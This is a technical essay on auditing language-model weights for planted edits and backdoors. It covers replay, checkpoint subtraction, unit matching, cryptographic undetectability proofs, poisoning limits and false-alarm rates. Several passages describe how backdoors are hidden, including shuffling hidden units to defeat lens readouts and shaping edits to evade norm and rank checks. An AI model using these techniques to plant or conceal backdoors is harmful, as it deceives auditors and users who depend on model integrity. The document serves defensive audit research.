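In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their system makes the trainer commit to all records before the auditor chooses which steps to check, so the trainer can't repair just those steps. Besides the saved weights, a replay needs the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Many public checkpoints contain only weights, which are enough for subtraction but not for exact replay.

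Even an exact replay checks only the steps it repeats. If someone edits the weights between two steps, all later steps are still correct computations from the altered weights, so only one transition is wrong. Xia and colleagues calculate that a random check of 10 out of 200 steps has a 5% chance of including the bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of including at least one if there are ten. These chances rise somewhat when each check replays everything since the previous checkpoint.

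Another experiment concentrated the checks on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the most unusual steps included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

Donaghy and colleagues object to partial checking because a few poisoned examples can install a backdoor. They want many volunteers to check different steps of Open-1B until they have covered every step. But no replay can expose a backdoor from the declared training data, because the honest computation produces the same backdoor. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

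### Looking for a jump at the end

An auditor who can't replay any training can still subtract the last saved checkpoint from the released model. If the developer claims they are the same model, the difference should be zero once both are in the same number format. Converting them first matters because rounding 32-bit weights to bf16 changes them by about 0.15% of their norm.

If training continued after that checkpoint, the difference contains the remaining honest updates as well as any edit made after training. Suppose 100 steps remained, the learning rate was 0.00001 and a typical weight is 0.02. Adam moves a weight by up to about the learning rate per step. If every step went in the same direction, a weight would move by 0.001, or 5% of its size. If the directions were random, it would move by about 0.0001, or 0.5%. Both changes are far smaller than the distance to a full rerun.

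An edit added after training appears as a jump in size, or as a new strong direction, compared with the differences between earlier checkpoints. The auditor can also use those earlier differences to see how ordinary training changes each matrix in this run, without doing new runs. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, so the auditor should compare the final difference mainly with recent ones and allow for the change in step size.

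This comparison misses any edit made before the last checkpoint, because both files then contain it. It also misses a backdoor learned gradually from poisoned data. An attacker with access to the whole archive could alter the last checkpoint too, which would move the jump to an earlier interval. If the developer published hashes of the checkpoints during training, the auditor would notice the replacement. A jump can also have an innocent cause, such as a release that averages several checkpoints.

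### Averaging several reproductions

When only complete reproductions are available, the auditor can average K of them and subtract the average from the suspect. Suppose each honest weight is a value μ common to all runs plus an independent deviation with variance σ². (In the earlier threshold formulas, σ² was the variance of the difference, not of one run.) With a single reproduction, μ cancels and the variances of two deviations add up to 2σ². With K reproductions, the average's deviation has variance σ²/K, so the noise variance is

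σ² + σ²/K = (1 + 1/K)σ²

The noise norm is proportional to the square root of this. Four reproductions reduce it by 21% and nine by 25%. No number of reproductions can reduce it by more than 29%, a factor of √2, because the suspect's own deviation from μ always remains.

For pretraining, this is a bad bargain. If all the runs have equal norms and the same-seed rerun's cosine of 0.11 with one another, μ accounts for 11% of the squared norm and the deviations for 89%. The noise norm is then

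√(0.89 × (1 + 1/K))

times the norm of the weights. This drops below 1 only with nine or more reruns, at a cost of about 6,700 GPU-hours for a one-billion-parameter model. Examining the suspect's matrix alone gives a noise norm of 1 for nothing. Averaging does weaken the strong directions that belong to individual reproductions, since each contributes only 1/K of its strength, but it leaves the suspect's own strong directions untouched.

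Averaging is more practical for fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues' later post-training runs took about 30 GPU-hours each, and a new seed changed the weights by an estimated 1.4% of their norm. Using the average of nine runs as the reference would reduce the noise to about 1.0%.

### Matching hidden units before subtracting

The auditor can also try to remove whatever part of the noise comes only from the order of the hidden units. A small example shows how large that part can be. Take an MLP with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first hidden unit copies the first input if it is positive and passes it to the first output, and the second does the same for the second input and output. Both weight matrices are

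| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |

and the input (3, 5) gives the output (3, 5). Now swap the two hidden units. This exchanges the rows of the up-projection and the columns of the down-projection, so both matrices become

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The hidden activity is now (5, 3), but the down-projection restores the order, so the output is still (3, 5), and it is also unchanged for every other input. Yet each matrix differs from its original by √2 times its own norm, the same distance as between two unrelated matrices of that norm.

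Swapping two hidden units, as in the example, also produces a rank-one difference. If w₁ and w₂ are their columns in the down-projection, the difference has w₂ − w₁ in one column, its negative in the other and zeros elsewhere. If the columns of the 2,048 × 8,192 matrix have equal length and unrelated directions, the norm of the difference is about 2.2% of the matrix's norm. That is slightly above the rank-one threshold for a full rerun, so a harmless swap could look like a factual edit. The auditor can recognize the swap because only two columns change, by equal and opposite amounts, and the matching rows of the up-projection and any gate are swapped too.

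Petrowitsch and colleagues used this symmetry to hide a backdoor. They shuffled the hidden units of their whale model, rescaled them by powers of two, and changed the neighbouring matrices to compensate, so the model computed exactly the same function. The best-ranked whale word in their J++-lens readout of the weight difference fell from 1st to 101st place, and with the simpler logit lens it fell from 28th to 2,032nd. Methods that compared the two models' internal activity or outputs gave the same ranks as before.

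If the base model is available, an auditor should be able to undo such a shuffle. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each shuffled unit should still point in nearly the same direction as its original and be almost unrelated to the other original units. The auditor can match each unit to its original by cosine similarity, which ignores the rescaling, and then restore its length.

Separately trained models are harder to match because a unit in one may have no close counterpart in the other. The auditor can run both on the same text, measure how strongly each pair of units correlates, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Reordering the suspect's units to fit the reproduction can reduce the noise without weakening a planted edit. If the edit has rank one, for example, shuffling its columns leaves its rank and norm unchanged.

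Matching would have to raise the cosine from 0.11 to more than 0.5 for plain subtraction to work better than looking at the suspect alone. At a cosine of 0.9, the distance formula gives a noise norm of 45% of the weight norm.

Reordering MLP units may not be enough, because transformers have other symmetries. RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change. It also scales each coordinate separately, but the neighbouring matrices can absorb that scaling. One can then rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust every matrix to keep the model's output the same. Chang and colleagues found rotated refusal directions, which suggests that separate runs differ at least partly in this way.

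### Noise and visible edits for each reference

The last column of the table applies the rank-one threshold to the 2,048 × 8,192 matrix, assuming its noise is proportional to the whole model's. The lower value is for unstructured noise. The higher value allows for a natural outlier as strong, relative to the noise, as the one in Altaf's mismatched OLMo pair. For the average and the suspect alone, the higher value assumes that the outlier belongs to the suspect.

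The number format can matter more than the noise when the threshold is very low. For weights near 0.02, saving in bf16 would erase much of an edit that is spread evenly over the matrix and smaller than about 0.3% of the matrix's norm.

| Reference | Noise as a share of the weight norm | Source of the noise figure | Smallest visible rank-one edit, as a share of the weight norm (all calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
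| Pre-edit copy in the same format | 0 | By definition | Any change |
| Bit-exact replay | 0 | Measured by Xia and colleagues for LoRA fine-tuning | Any change during the replayed steps |
| Exact repeat of a short DPO stage | 0.05% | Distance measured by Chang and colleagues, weight norm estimated | 0.0008% to 0.004% |
| Fine-tuning repeated elsewhere, same seed | 0.4% | Distance measured by Chang and colleagues, weight norm estimated | 0.006% to 0.03% |
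| Checkpoint 100 steps before the end | 0.5% to 5% | Calculated from an assumed learning rate | 0.008% to 0.4% |
| Ordinary replay of the first 100 steps | 2% | Measured by Chang and colleagues | 0.03% to 0.15% |
| Base model before instruction tuning | 1% to 13% | Measured by Altaf | 0.02% to 1% |
| Full rerun, matched to a cosine of 0.9 | 45% | Calculated from an assumed cosine | 0.7% to 3.4% |
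| Average of nine full reruns | 99% | Calculated | 1.6% to 10% |
| No reference, suspect's matrix alone | 100% | By definition | 1.6% to 10% |
| One full same-seed rerun | 134% | Measured by Chang and colleagues | 2.1% to 10% |

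## Edits made to resemble ordinary training differences

The detection thresholds given so far apply to editors who don't try to hide. A ROME edit has rank one because its formula produces a rank-one update, but an editor doesn't need to use that shape. Someone who expects an auditor to check norms, ranks and layer shares can design an edit with those checks in mind. In recent experiments by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues, backdoors evaded detection by weight-difference statistics with no measured loss of effectiveness. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that an informed editor hasn't changed the weights, although it may still rule out a careless one.

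The backdoors in those experiments evaded particular statistics, and a different statistic might have detected them. Cryptographers have asked more generally whether a backdoor can evade every test an auditor could run on the weights.

### What a proof of undetectability promises

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one that returns a network and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm, given all the weights and the training data, can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

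"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a trainer can backdoor certain networks with one hidden layer so that no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly trained ones, even by reading the weights. The weights into the hidden layer are random numbers from a normal distribution, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof still holds if the trainer reveals those numbers afterwards. The paper also gives a construction for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who query the model without reading its weights.

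The version of the white-box proof for cosine units relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. The version for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which is closely related to the auditor's problem of finding a planted edit in noise.

### Why a sparse direction is hard to find

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which data vary most. Treat the incoming weights of each hidden unit as one data point with d coordinates. In the honest network, these weights have variance 1 in every direction. In the backdoored network, their covariance matrix is

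I + θvvᵀ

so the variance along one secret direction v is 1 + θ. The direction is sparse, meaning that only k of its d coordinates are non-zero. The auditor has to decide which of the two distributions the weights came from.

This is the earlier rank-one problem in a different form, because the extra variance amounts to adding a random column times the row vᵀ to a matrix of noise. With 10,000 units, 10,000 incoming weights each, and θ = 0.8, the planted matrix has a norm of about √(0.8 × 10,000) = 89. This is below the threshold (mn)^(1/4) = 100, so the largest singular value stays where it would be with noise alone.

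Now suppose that v has 100 non-zero coordinates, each 0.1 or −0.1. Someone who knows v can multiply the matrix by it and find a variance of about 1.8 across the 10,000 units, which is 57 standard deviations above 1. An auditor with unlimited time could also detect the edit by trying every direction of this kind, because in an honest matrix the highest variance along any of them would almost certainly be below 1.6. But there are more than 10²⁷¹ such directions, and nobody knows a fast way to find the planted one.

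The belief that no fast test can reliably detect the ReLU backdoor rests on the planted clique conjecture. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other, groups of more than about 27 who all know one another practically never arise by chance. A group of 30 people whom someone had secretly introduced to each other would be unmistakable once found, but no known fast method detects groups much smaller than the square root of the population, here 100. The conjecture is that no such method exists. A fast, reliable test for the backdoor would also solve this problem, so if the conjecture is true, no combination of singular values, entry sizes and other efficiently computed statistics can reliably detect the backdoor.

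The result is a reason for caution about language models, but it does not closely describe them. Pretraining changes all the weights, and even same-seed reruns end up nearly unrelated, so little of their common starting point can have survived. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would persist through further training. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key.

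One proposed defense is to take the choice of random numbers away from the trainer. The client could supply them, or several independent servers could generate them together. An open training run with a public seed already provides part of this protection. If an outsider can regenerate the released initial weights from the seed with standard software, a dishonest developer could have chosen among seeds but could not have designed the weights freely.

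### Extending the proof to pretrained classifiers

The proof requires knowing exactly how honest weights are distributed, but a pretrained network is a single set of weights with no known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) constructs a distribution by adding random noise to a clean image classifier, in amounts too small to change its predictions. A sound detector has to accept these noisy copies because they behave like the original.

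The backdoored classifier has the same kind of noise plus a sparse hidden direction in each altered layer. After subtracting the original weights, the auditor must decide whether the remainder is plain noise or noise with extra variance along a secret direction, which is sparse PCA again. By the theorem, if the hardness assumption holds, the advantage of any efficient test over guessing shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, even when the auditor knows the original weights.

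An auditor who has the original file would still see changes throughout the altered columns, and an honest publisher would rarely have a reason to add random noise to a finished model. The theorem is only about hiding the backdoor within that noise. Such a backdoor is a greater problem for an auditor whose only reference already differs from the suspect in every weight.

The experiments also show a gap between the theorem and real networks. Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on three image datasets, altering only the final fully connected layers. Average attack success ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

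The noisy clean copies lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the backdoored ResNet-18 fell from 86.8% to 78.3% on one dataset and from 94.3% to 85.2% on another. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy could often have told the two apart with an ordinary test set. This check would be much less useful for the vision transformer, which lost less than 1.5 points on every dataset.

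The theorem applies as layers grow ever wider and gives no rate at which the auditor's advantage shrinks, so it guarantees nothing specific for a layer of fixed width. Its assumed upper limit on the hidden variance also needs to be lowered. The experiments use hidden directions with about √d non-zero coordinates. At that sparsity, the limit is slightly above the level at which the largest singular value starts to reveal the direction, so the problem can't be hard all the way up to the limit.

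### Backdoors that unlimited computing can't detect

Sparse PCA hides a direction only from fast algorithms. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power has no test that can separate them well.

A planted edit can resemble ordinary training differences because honest networks contain the same weakness. If you draw 20 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and put a plus or minus sign in front of each, there are about a million ways to choose the signs, and the best one typically brings the sum to within about 0.00001 of zero. Each additional number doubles the possibilities, so the best sum gets closer to zero but becomes harder to find. Similarly, for a random matrix that turns long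 inputs into shorter outputs, some patterns of plus and minus ones make all the outputs nearly zero, and finding one is believed to be infeasible at large sizes. The dishonest trainer picks the pattern first and then generates a matrix to fit it. An auditor who found such a pattern by exhaustive search still couldn't tell whether it was planted, because honest matrices have them too.

Adding the pattern to any input barely changes the network's output, so the pattern's owner can create two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Unlike the other backdoors, this one doesn't let the owner choose an answer.

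The theorem covers networks whose first layer is a random matrix that stays fixed during training and maps the input to a shorter vector, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. Current language models don't meet the first condition, because training changes their embeddings.

The bound on detection can also be weak at realistic sizes. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, an auditor's greatest possible advantage is √(m/n), where n is the length of the input and m is the length of the first layer's output. If the layer shortens its input tenfold, the bound is about 0.32. Lowering it to 0.01 would require shortening the input 10,000-fold. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly this order, so a better proof couldn't lower the bound much.

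The earlier cosine construction has been criticized because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to a class of language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for rewriting a program so that its inner workings stay hidden. The technique is far from practical, and even the honest models in that work have to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't.

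### Backdoors that a model has to learn

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less freedom. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning was unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related claim about recovering the trigger.

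If training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others, then running that training and checking the model for misbehaviour is a way to learn to recognize the trigger from 10,000 examples. An auditor with 10,000 comparable examples could do the same. If the trigger rule were too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training would have failed too. This holds even if the attacker keeps a secret key, as long as the key affects training only through the labels.

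Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Accuracy counts triggers and non-triggers equally, so guessing scores 50%.

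| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90% to 94% | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 82% to 87% | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Both rules were secret, but the defender failed only where the attacker also failed. With the hard rule, the attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

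The assumption about examples is demanding, because an auditor who has just downloaded a file has no triggered inputs, let alone 10,000 with correct labels. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained labels by running a trigger-search method on the suspect model. When the trigger was a combination of one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. Combinations of three to eight strings needed roughly three times as many examples, and most runs failed with ten. The search also used the exact reply that the backdoor produced, which a real auditor usually wouldn't know.

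Kaneko's result doesn't support the shape test either. It concerns relearning the trigger from examples and doesn't use the difference matrix. A backdoor can be easy to relearn this way and still have an ordinary norm and rank. Khilar presents the trigger traces in small fine-tuned models as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but Kaneko's proof doesn't imply that any particular weight statistic will contain such a trace.

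These arguments don't cover much of what an auditor of language models would encounter. ROME and BadEdit change the weights directly after training, so Kaneko's proof doesn't apply to them. The undetectability proofs don't apply either, because they concern specially constructed changes to other kinds of network. It is still an open question whether someone could hide a factual edit to a language model from every efficient test.

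### Harmless changes with the same shape

An auditor can also make the opposite error and treat an innocent change as an attack. Developers often modify finished models in ways that are local or low-rank. Suppose a developer trains a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single down-projection to correct the model's date format, then merges it into the weights. The difference from the earlier release has the same structure as a ROME edit.

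| Legitimate change | Difference from the earlier release | Planted change with the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter merged into one matrix | Rank one, all in that matrix | ROME edit |
| Batch of outdated facts corrected with MEMIT | Low rank in a few neighbouring layers | BadEdit backdoor |
| Rank-8 adapter merged into every layer | Rank of at most 8 in each matrix | LoRA backdoor |
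| Training for a few newly used tokens | A few embedding rows | Embedding trojan |
| Repair of one corrupted weight | A single entry | Bit flip written to the file |

A patched layer can look suspicious too. If a developer finds that a conversion error damaged layer 12 and restores it, that layer accounts for 100% of the weight difference. Adding tokens may change the size of the embedding matrix, so the auditor has to match the old rows before subtracting. The new rows have no counterpart in the reference, and a trigger could be among them.

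The shape of a weight change therefore shows that someone changed the model in a particular way, but not why they did it. Even tests that examine the content of a change can mislead. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' work, for example, the honest control models gave nearly the same trigger rankings as the backdoored ones.

Documentation helps if it is specific enough to check. For example, a developer who reports merging an adapter can publish the adapter file, and the auditor can then subtract (α/r)BA from the weight difference. If only rounding error remains, the declared adapter accounts for the whole change. The auditor would still have to test what the adapter does.

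### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose an auditor compares each of 10,000 models with its earlier release. Of these, 20 contain a planted malicious edit and 600 contain a legitimate change of the same shape. The auditor's test flags 90% of each group and 1% of the remaining models.

| Invented example | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious edit | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Legitimate change of the same shape | 600 | 540 | 60 |
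| Neither | 9,380 | 94 | 9,286 |
| Total | 10,000 | 652 | 9,348 |

Only 18 of the 652 flagged models, or 2.8%, are malicious. Better noise estimates would raise that share only to 3.2%, even if they stopped the test from flagging any model in the last group. Documentation would help more. If it let the auditor set aside 95% of the flagged legitimate changes, 139 flagged models would remain, and 13% of them would be malicious.

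A model that passes the test has a 0.02% chance of being malicious, down from 0.2% before the test. This drop depends on the editors not knowing about the test. If all 20 editors knew about it, and the test flagged their models only as often as unchanged ones, the chance would still be 0.2% after a pass.
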